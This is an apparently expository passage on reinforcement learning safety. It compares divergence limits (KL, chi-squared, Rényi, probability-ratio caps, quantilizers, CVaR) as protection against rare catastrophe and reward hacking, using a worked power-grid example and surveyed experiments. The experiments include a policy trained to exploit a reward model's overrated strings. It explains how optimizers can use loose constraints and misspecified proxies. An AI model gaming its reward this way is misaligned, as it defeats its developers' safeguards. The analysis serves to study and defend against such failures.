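The same theory covers language models if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Recent papers still make TRPO's substitution. In *EPIC* (October 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues described how TRPO replaced the limit on KL at every state with a limit on the average "for tractability". Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, give the same reason for using an average over a batch of responses in place of the worst case. *Rethinking the Divergence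 Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses an average from the outset, the expected sum of total variation over all the tokens in a response.

The divergence between two policies depends heavily on whether it is summed or averaged over steps. In the grid example, the total variation between the two policies is almost 1 in the critical state and 0 elsewhere, which gives a sum of 0.1 per episode but a mean of only 0.0001 per step.

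Averages have a good theoretical argument in their favour as well as a practical one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove two bounds on how far expected reward can fall short of its estimate. If responses have $T$ tokens and rewards are at most $\xi$ in size, the shortfall is at most

$$2\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2 \qquad \text{and also at most} \qquad 4\xi\, \bar D,$$

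where $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation in any state and $\bar D$ is the expected sum over a response. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens, and the two policies differ by 0.5 at one token in one response out of a hundred and agree everywhere else. The bound from the maximum is then about $500{,}000\,\xi$, and the bound from the average is $0.02\,\xi$. For the expected score on a set of mathematics problems, the average is clearly the better quantity to watch, since a rare change can do only limited damage to the score. With a catastrophe, $\xi$ has to be as large as the harm, and 2% of that may be far too much.

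Most developers use PPO's clipping rule instead of limiting either quantity directly. Once the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the training objective no longer rewards moving it further out. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip token by token, while Ling-2.6 clips whole responses. If every ratio stayed between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, the maximum KL would be at most about $\epsilon^2/2$. Clipping doesn't ensure this, because it only removes the incentive to move a ratio further out, and only for sampled tokens.

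Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is the wrong thing to limit. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although very little probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and is not clipped. They replace the ratio with an estimate of total variation or KL, which makes training faster and more stable. But if the grid agent's probability of taking the destructive action rose from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01, the ratio would be a million, while total variation would be only 0.01. PPO would clip that change if the action ever appeared in a batch, whereas a limit on total variation might well allow it.

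Their experiments also show that a few large changes in probability can make training collapse, although that is a much milder event than the loss of a power grid. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve some of the time, and looked for the updates that caused the collapse. Blocking updates that punished a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 prevented the collapse. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only those where the probability had fallen by at least 0.8 was not enough.

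Token-by-token rules compare how two models continue a given text, but not how likely each model is to have produced that text. In *EPIC*, Li and colleagues instead limit the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole opening passages, with an allowance that grows in proportion to passage length. An opening passage is a state, so the method compares how often the two models reach each state. It beat response-level clipping by 6.5 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues had already argued, on safety grounds, for comparing state visits in reinforcement learning generally.

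### Comparing the states that policies reach

Their example is an autonomous car on a coastal highway beside a cliff. The trusted policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The proxy reward favours reaching the destination quickly and gives too little weight to staying on the road. Making a sharp right turn slightly more likely is a small change in the car's action probabilities, but it can send the car over the edge. A limit on changes to the action probabilities would have to be so tight to prevent this that the car could hardly improve. The states the car visits change much more, because the learned policy often ends up off the cliff and the trusted policy never does.

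A two-state version shows how the small change builds up. Suppose the trusted policy turns off the road with probability 0.0001 per step and the learned policy with probability 0.01, and a car that has left the road never returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the KL between their action probabilities, averaged over the learned policy's visits, is only about 0.018, but the discounted share of time off the road rises from about 1% to about 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy with an arbitrarily small action divergence loses nearly all the reward there is to lose, while every optimal policy has an arbitrarily large divergence.

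Visitation distributions behave better. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1,

$$\big|J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R) - J(\pi,R)\big| \le \sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big|.$$

This follows from writing each return as a weighted sum of rewards. It holds for the true reward even though the designer doesn't know that reward. This is the strongest form of the claim that nobody needs a list of bad states.

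The final version of the paper has a more refined result, which uses the fact that a proxy is usually good for something. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, and let $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ be their standard deviations over the same pairs. Let $G$ be the learned policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde G$ be its gain in proxy return, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Theorem 5.1 states that

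$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r},$$

provided that $\mu_\pi$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so that the learned policy visits no state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

To see where this comes from, let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $\tilde z - rz$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the learned policy can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward. With $r = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If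 the divergence is 4, the same proxy gain is compatible with a true loss of a quarter of a standard deviation.

This condition also rules out any improvement that requires doing something new. The grid example meets this condition, so only the chi-squared term offers protection there.

The values of $r$ and $\sigma_R$ are then hard to estimate, because a rare catastrophe can dominate both without showing up in any sample. The grid's reference policy spends about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ of its time in the catastrophic state. Suppose ordinary true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, and each step in the catastrophic state has a true reward of −1 million that the proxy misses. Then $\sigma_R$ is about 22, and $r$ is about 0.036. A designer who estimated them from a million steps would almost certainly get about 1 for $\sigma_R$ and 0.8 for $r$, and would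 set the penalty too low.

### How well the method works

The theorem suggests maximizing $J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. No simple formula gives the visits of a neural-network policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. With ideal training, its output $\hat d(s,a)$ equals $\log\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)$. They alternate between updating the discriminator on samples from both policies and updating the agent with PPO on the adjusted reward

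$$\tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\; e^{\hat d(s,a)},$$

where $\hat\chi^2$ is the current estimate of the divergence. The agent thus pays most for state-action pairs that it visits far more often than the reference policy does. They call the algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

This should work well against the grid's learned policy. In 1,000 episodes, the learned policy would destroy the grid about 100 times and the reference policy almost certainly never would, so the discriminator could easily tell them apart. If the learned policy destroyed the grid only once in 100,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 from each policy would probably contain no example for the discriminator to learn from.

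Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. Each task has a proxy reward that an agent can exploit, such as one for insulin dosing that gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

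| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities (chi-squared) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on state-action visits (chi-squared) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

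The most striking results came from the glucose test, where the policy trained without a penalty did about eight times worse than the reference policy. A penalty on action probabilities prevented this but brought no improvement. A penalty on visits achieved most of the improvement that was possible with the true reward. These results use the best penalty weights, which somewhat overstates performance because a designer without the true reward couldn't choose weights this way, but the visit-based penalties also did well over a wider range of weights. The researchers ran a fifth test on language-model training, where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because a whole response counts as one action. They expect the two to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

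All these figures are average returns, so they don't test for rare catastrophe. If the best glucose policy did as badly as the unpenalized one in one of every thousand episodes, its average would fall by about 0.55. That is less than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.6, so the table would look much the same.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further by training against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy, and they report better worst-case performance than ORPO. But "worst case" here refers to the choice of reward function, so a policy can have a good expected return under every candidate reward and still fail badly in a few episodes.

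### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on visits can also fail to separate good changes from bad ones, which is its main purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy improves on the reference policy by both the proxy and the true reward, even though the lower bound in their theorem is never above zero for any policy.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often something similar happens in four gridworlds. In each they trained a safe policy, a good policy that had access to the true reward, and a hacking policy. They then scored each one by its observed return $J$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence $D$ of its visits from those of the safe policy. The good policy beats the safe one only if

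$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{good}}},$$

and, if the hacking policy is farther from the safe one than the good policy is, the good policy beats the hacking one only if

$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{good}}}.$$

Suppose the safe, good and hacking policies have observed returns of 10, 12 and 30, and the good and hacking policies have divergences of 1 and 3 from the safe policy. For the good policy to have the highest penalized return, $\lambda$ would have to be below 2 (to outscore the safe policy) and above 9 (to outscore the hacking policy), which is impossible.

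Often no weight met both conditions. For policies that choose actions with probabilities based on the actions' estimated values, a suitable weight existed in all 10 runs of one gridworld but in none of the runs of the other three. For policies that usually take the action with the highest estimated value, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the gridworld and the divergence. No weight worked in any run of the Rocks and Diamonds gridworld, where flipping a switch makes a worthless rock appear ten times as valuable as a diamond.

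Opryshko and colleagues used this test to support their own method, which needs no reference policy but needs some initial data free of hacking. The test also compares only three policies. ORPO might find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without hacking, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato environment, and a large enough weight would at least keep the agent close to the safe policy. In most of the runs, however, the hacking policy ranked first at every weight low enough for the good policy to beat the safe one.

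## How much catastrophe a small divergence permits

We can use the energy-grid example to calculate how much risk of catastrophe a limit on divergence still allows. In that example, the probability of catastrophe is $p = 0.1$ under the learned policy and $q = 10^{-9}$ under the reference policy.

### Averaging over steps

In the critical state, which accounts for one step in 10,000, the learned policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes with probability $10^{-8}$. The KL there is $\log 10^8 \approx 18.4$. The two policies agree everywhere else, so the mean over all steps is

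$$10^{-4} \times 18.4 \approx 0.0018.$$

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" used a typical limit of 0.01. That is more than five times the policy's divergence when $p = 0.1$, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

If episodes lasted 100,000 steps and everything else stayed the same, the mean KL would fall to about 0.00002, although the agent would destroy the grid just as often. Discounting has a similar effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critical state's weight is $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{500} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the mean KL is about 0.00012.

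TRPO measures KL in the other direction, with the old policy first. A policy that always took the destructive action would have an infinite divergence, because it would never take the safe actions that the old policy nearly always takes. But a policy that takes the destructive action 90% of the time has a KL of only $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ in the critical state, and a mean KL of 0.00023 across states. In this direction, it hardly matters how rarely the old policy took the destructive action, and the result would be the same if it never did.

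A mean KL divergence of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, and this total limits the probability of catastrophe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, advise people who train language models to think about total KL because an agent can concentrate a fixed total in one early change that alters everything after it.

### From a total to a probability

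The probability of a whole episode is a product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. When one divides an episode's probability under the learned policy by its probability under the reference policy, everything that belongs to the environment cancels. Only the action probabilities remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. This is the chain rule for KL:

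$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{episodes}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

In the grid example it comes to $0.1 \times 18.4 = 1.84$ nats, the unit of KL when one uses natural logarithms.

Now suppose someone records only whether each episode ended in catastrophe. Discarding information can't increase a divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. So the KL between the two yes-or-no records is at most the KL between episodes. If $D$ is the limit on total KL, then

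$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; D.$$

For the grid's learned policy the left-hand side is 1.75, slightly below 1.84, as it should be. The inequality has no simple solution for $p$, but the terms $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ are never below $-\log 2$, which gives a looser bound that is easier to read:

$$p \;\le\; \frac{D + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}.$$

The reference policy's safety enters only through a logarithm. That is the main weakness of KL as protection against rare catastrophe.

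Reducing each episode to a yes-or-no record also gives bounds for the other divergences. A total variation of at most $\delta$ gives $p \le q + \delta$. A chi-squared divergence of at most $\delta$ gives $p \le q + \sqrt{\delta\, q(1-q)}$. If no episode may be more than $c$ times as likely under the learned policy as under the reference policy, then $p \le cq$. The table shows the largest $p$ that each limit allows for different values of $q$.

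| Limit, over whole episodes | $q = 0$ | $q = 10^{-9}$ | $q = 10^{-6}$ | $q = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 0.1 nats | 0 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| KL at most 10 nats | 0 | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 0 | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.1% |
| Probability ratio at most 10 | 0 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 1% |

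These are upper bounds, and an environment may not let the agent reach them. In the grid, for instance, $p$ can't exceed 0.1, because the critical state doesn't come up more often than that. But the bounds can be nearly tight. With a total divergence of 0.1 nats, the grid agent could take the destructive action in 6.8% of its visits to the critical state, which gives a $p$ of 0.68%, almost exactly the figure in the table.

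Cutting the reference policy's probability of catastrophe from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ lowers the ceiling under the tighter KL limit only from 1.2% to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues say that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy, but this holds only if the limit is tiny. Holding $p$ to one in a million when $q$ is one in a billion requires a total KL limit of about 0.000006 nats, or $6 \times 10^{-9}$ per step over 1,000 steps. In their language-model experiments, Cohen and colleagues used limits of 10 and 20 nats for episodes of 256 tokens. A limit of 20 nats would allow an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy to happen 97% of the time.

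The column for $q = 0$ shows that a limit on total variation allows things the reference policy never does, while any finite limit on KL or chi-squared rules them out. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes reward under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the proxy reward, however well the reference policy behaves. They therefore consider KL safer, and the table supports this conclusion.

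Chi-squared does much better than KL, but $10^{-5}$ is still 10,000 times the reference policy's rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of divergences that connects all but one of the rows. The Rényi divergence of order $m$ is

$$D_m(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{m-1}\log \sum_x P(x)^m\, Q(x)^{1-m}.$$

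As $m$ approaches 1 it becomes KL. At $m = 2$ it is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as $m$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. If one applies it to the yes-or-no records and keeps only the catastrophe's term in the sum, a limit of $\delta$ gives

$$p \;\le\; \big(q\,e^{\delta}\big)^{1-1/m}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $q = 10^{-9}$, the bound on $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for order 2, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for order 4 and $9 \times 10^{-9}$ for order 10. As the order increases, the bound gets closer to being proportional to $q$.

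All of these bounds require a value for $q$, and people seldom have a good estimate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which studies agents that learn to imitate a human demonstrator, observes that humans keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%. If we know only that $q$ is below 1%, a KL limit of 0.1 nats guarantees only that $p$ is below about 8%, and a ratio cap of 10 guarantees only that it is below 10%. The cap gives a far tighter bound than the KL limit when $q$ is tiny, but someone has to establish that $q$ is that small.

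### Quantilizers

An agent that respects a cap on the ratio is fairly easy to describe. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed one in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Rank the available actions by expected proxy reward.
2. Keep the top fraction $f$, measured by how often the reference policy would choose them.
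3. Choose at random from these, in the same proportions as the reference policy.

Since the retained actions made up a fraction $f$ of the reference policy's choices, the probability of each one rises by a factor of $1/f$ (or less, for an action that straddles the threshold). All others drop to zero. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a),$$

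where $P$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $Q$ is the reference policy's. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore cause at most ten times the reference policy's expected harm, whatever the harm is and whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. If $c$ is 1 for actions that lead to catastrophe and 0 for all others, the inequality says that $p \le q/f$. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. The reason is simple: once no action may exceed $1/f$ times its reference probability, the best one can do is to raise the highest-ranked actions to that ceiling.

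The guarantee takes a different form if we know only that the reference policy does well on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and the reference policy loses at most $k$ from it on average, a quantilizer loses at most $k/f$. But if the remainder can be positive without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, because rare large gains may offset rare disasters in the reference policy's average, and the quantilizer might keep the disasters without the gains. The quantilizer must also do only things the reference policy sometimes does, since Carey proves that any other strategy can incur an unlimited hidden loss.

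Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. They earned more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy, but one clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping-robot task. The approximation matters more for rare catastrophe than these scores do, because Carey trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and nothing prevents such a network from giving an action that never appears in the data fifty times its original probability.

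MIRI notes that repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose a catastrophe requires nine particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.1, so $q = 10^{-9}$. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each decision can take all nine with certainty. The probability ratio stays within the cap of 10 at every step, but reaches a billion over the episode. Applying the quantilizer to whole plans avoids this, though there are vastly more plans than actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Its method generalizes repeated quantilization by assuming that costs are independent, which doesn't fit a catastrophe made up of nine individually harmless actions.

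Language-model developers already use a method with a similar cap. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A catastrophic response can be picked only if it appears among the $n$, so $p \le nq$. With $n = 16$, a catastrophe probability of one in a billion under the reference model becomes at most 16 in a billion. Best-of-$n$ has a KL of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which follows from letting $m$ go to 1 in a formula by Zhang and colleagues. For $n = 16$, this bound is about 1.84 nats. The grid's learned policy has the same KL but a catastrophe probability of 0.1. Policies with the same total KL can therefore differ in their probability of catastrophe by a factor of more than six million.

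### Why an optimizer would use the room

A loose limit isn't dangerous unless something pushes the agent towards the catastrophe. The push comes from the proxy reward, if it happens to overvalue the catastrophic outcome. Suppose the destructive action in the grid example raises the episode's proxy return by $g$, without discounting, and training maximizes proxy return minus $\lambda$ times total KL. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking the destructive action by an exponential factor:

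$$\frac{\pi(\text{destroy})}{1-\pi(\text{destroy})} = \frac{10^{-8}}{1-10^{-8}}\; e^{g/\lambda}.$$

The agent takes the action more than half the time once $g$ exceeds $18.4\lambda$. If the reference policy took the action with probability $10^{-12}$, the threshold would rise only to $27.6\lambda$. So when the penalty weight is small, a modest overestimate is enough to make the agent usually take the action, even if the proxy reward is bounded.

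Tests of the reward model probably won't reveal such an error, because an error confined to one outcome that has probability $10^{-9}$ under the reference policy adds only a billionth of its size to the average error on that policy's data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the related point that a KL penalty amplifies whatever part of a reward is spurious. It gives a two-outcome example in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looks predictive in training.

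*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which adds a chi-squared term to the usual KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\lambda}$ times as likely as before. With the chi-squared term, the factor is at most about $1 + R/\lambda$, up to a constant. For $R = 20\lambda$, these factors are 485 million and 21. In the grid's critical state, where a single decision matters, the policy would take the destructive action on about 83% of visits under the KL penalty alone, and on about two in ten million with the chi-squared term.

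The benefit depends on keeping the penalty weight fixed. With a fixed weight, each further increase in a rare outcome's probability ratio adds a larger penalty, which soon outweighs the gain from a bounded reward. A fixed limit on chi-squared divergence instead lets an optimizer use all the allowed divergence on one outcome if it has no better use for it, which is how a limit of 0.1 allows a ratio of 10,000. A training loop that keeps adjusting the weight to hit a target divergence acts like a fixed limit.

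Huang and colleagues also prove that their method needs relatively few human preference ratings to come close to any policy that the reference policy's data covers well. But this guarantee is about expected reward, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings. Ignoring constants, it would take about a trillion ratings to reduce the error to a millionth of the reward range, so the guarantee can't rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

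### Heavy-tailed rewards

A small KL divergence gives even less protection when proxy rewards can be extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean, there is a distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from $Q$.

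The construction is short. Choose a constant $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$. Scale up all outcomes above $t$ evenly until their total probability is $c/t$, and scale down the rest. Since each of these outcomes is worth more than $t$, the mean rises by at least about $c$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$, the KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

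For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases, while the gain stays at least $c$.

Suppose the reference policy's return exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ above 1. With $c = 100$ and $t$ = one million, the new policy gets a return above a million in one episode out of 10,000. Its average return is higher by about 150, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.003 nats. Raising $t$ to one billion gives the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.000005 nats. If the tail were $e^{-x}$ instead, a gain of 100 by the same method would require a divergence of about 100 nats. Theorem 2 confirms that for light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean.

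Theorem 3 extends the result to language models whose return depends only on the finished response. Kwa and colleagues scale up the probabilities of whole responses according to their return, as above. They leave the relative probabilities of responses with equal returns unchanged, so the KL between response distributions equals the KL between return distributions. They then derive the token probabilities that produce this distribution. By the chain rule, the total KL over all tokens is just as small, so constraining the total instead of the mean doesn't rule out this policy.

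KL divergence depends on how often a policy does something, not on how extreme the thing is. An optimizer with a fixed KL budget can therefore make its rare hacks more severe without increasing its KL. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because they show that the proxy reward can go to infinity while true performance ends up no better than the reference policy's, which is not in itself a catastrophe. But if harm itself is heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to it as well as to reward, so some policy with a tiny KL has enormous expected harm.

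Kwa and colleagues say that the weakness lies in KL itself and remains when KL is measured between visitation distributions, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in some of their tests. The grid example supports this when visits are discounted. With all steps weighted equally, the learned policy spends about 5% of its time in the catastrophic state, and the KL between visitation distributions is about 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that KL falls to about 0.01. The chi-squared divergence between the visitation distributions is about 5 million with equal weights and still about 65,000 with discounting, so in a case like this the choice of divergence matters far more than whether it is measured over actions or visits.

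### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues agree that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and designers often clip rewards anyway. But clipping causes a problem if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Clipping also doesn't change the table above, since a bounded proxy can still favour a catastrophe by more than $18.4\lambda$.

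Another reply is that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two small open ones, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models' scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that Starling rated highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats. An optimizer could get much more reward in ordinary ways with the same divergence.

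Light-tailed error alone doesn't guarantee that optimization improves true performance. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, true performance grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent, because earlier experiments found that strong optimization lowers true quality even when the reward model's error is light-tailed.

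Deliberately adding a heavy tail to the reward does cause problems. Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training loop adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote sensible text that overused "the", then text containing little else, while the proxy reward passed one billion.

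Zhang and colleagues ran a more systematic version in 2026. They raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger model rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from the reference model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they mostly rose and levelled off. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the higher orders because every penalty had the same weight. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the same policy change incurs a larger penalty at a higher order.

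They also prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ but excludes power laws like the $1/x^3$ in the example above. For power laws, a chi-squared limit still keeps the proxy reward finite if the variance is finite, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assume light tails, and as of June 2026 the paper still listed heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

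Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues weakens the argument from light tails more directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the response's tokens without the prompt. This time they did not stretch the scores. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavy upper tail as the policy found strings that the reward model overrated, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. The setup is artificial, but the result suggests that a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on ordinary text and heavy-tailed on text that an optimizer finds.

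Training might never find a rare catastrophe. If $q$ is one in a billion, the reference policy would have to run for about 700 million episodes to have an even chance of producing the catastrophe at least once. An algorithm that learns only from sampled episodes can't reinforce an outcome it has never sampled, and a reward large enough to matter despite the outcome's rarity would stand out in the training logs. This is probably the best reason to think that catastrophe is much less likely in current systems than the table allows. The protection is weaker when the agent can reach the catastrophe gradually. In this experiment, the attacking model needed only eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, because slightly overrated strings led it to more overrated ones. An agent that plans with a model of its environment might not need to sample the catastrophe at all.

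## The case for limiting the worst fraction of episodes

Limits on expected cost and on average divergence can allow a few terrible episodes because the average also includes many harmless ones. One remedy is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction of episodes. At level $\alpha = 0.1$ and with a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes may cost at most 25 units on average.

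Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a simple example of the difference. Suppose 90 out of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is well within a budget of 25, but the CVaR at level 0.1 is 100. (Some papers label the same quantity by the share of episodes left out, so their "CVaR at 95%" is the average of the worst 5%.)

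### CVaR as a threshold and as a reweighting

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, and let $(x)^+$ be the larger of $x$ and 0. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use the standard optimization formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $w$ is the cost at which the tail begins. Raising $w$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $\Pr(C>w)/\alpha$ times that amount. The sum is therefore smallest when a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed $w$. The second term is then the average amount by which those episodes exceed $w$, so the sum is their average cost. The formula is useful in training because the expression in braces is an ordinary expectation, so an algorithm can estimate it from sampled episodes and adjust $w$ together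 with the policy.

CVaR is also the worst expected cost that an adversary could produce by changing how likely each episode is, within limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_\xi\, \mathbb{E}[\xi\, C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies each episode's probability. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) puts it, the adversary can raise the probability density of any outcome by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. To see why the two formulas agree, take any permitted $\xi$ and any $w$. Then

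$$\mathbb{E}[\xi C] = w + \mathbb{E}[\xi (C-w)] \le w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)^+\big],$$

so no reweighting can exceed the minimum in the first formula. The adversary reaches that minimum by giving the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes the full weight $1/\alpha$ and all other episodes a weight of zero.

If a policy makes no episode more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does, its expected cost can't exceed the reference policy's CVaR at level 0.1, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of the reference policy's episodes. A quantilizer satisfies the same kind of cap on how much more likely an episode can become.

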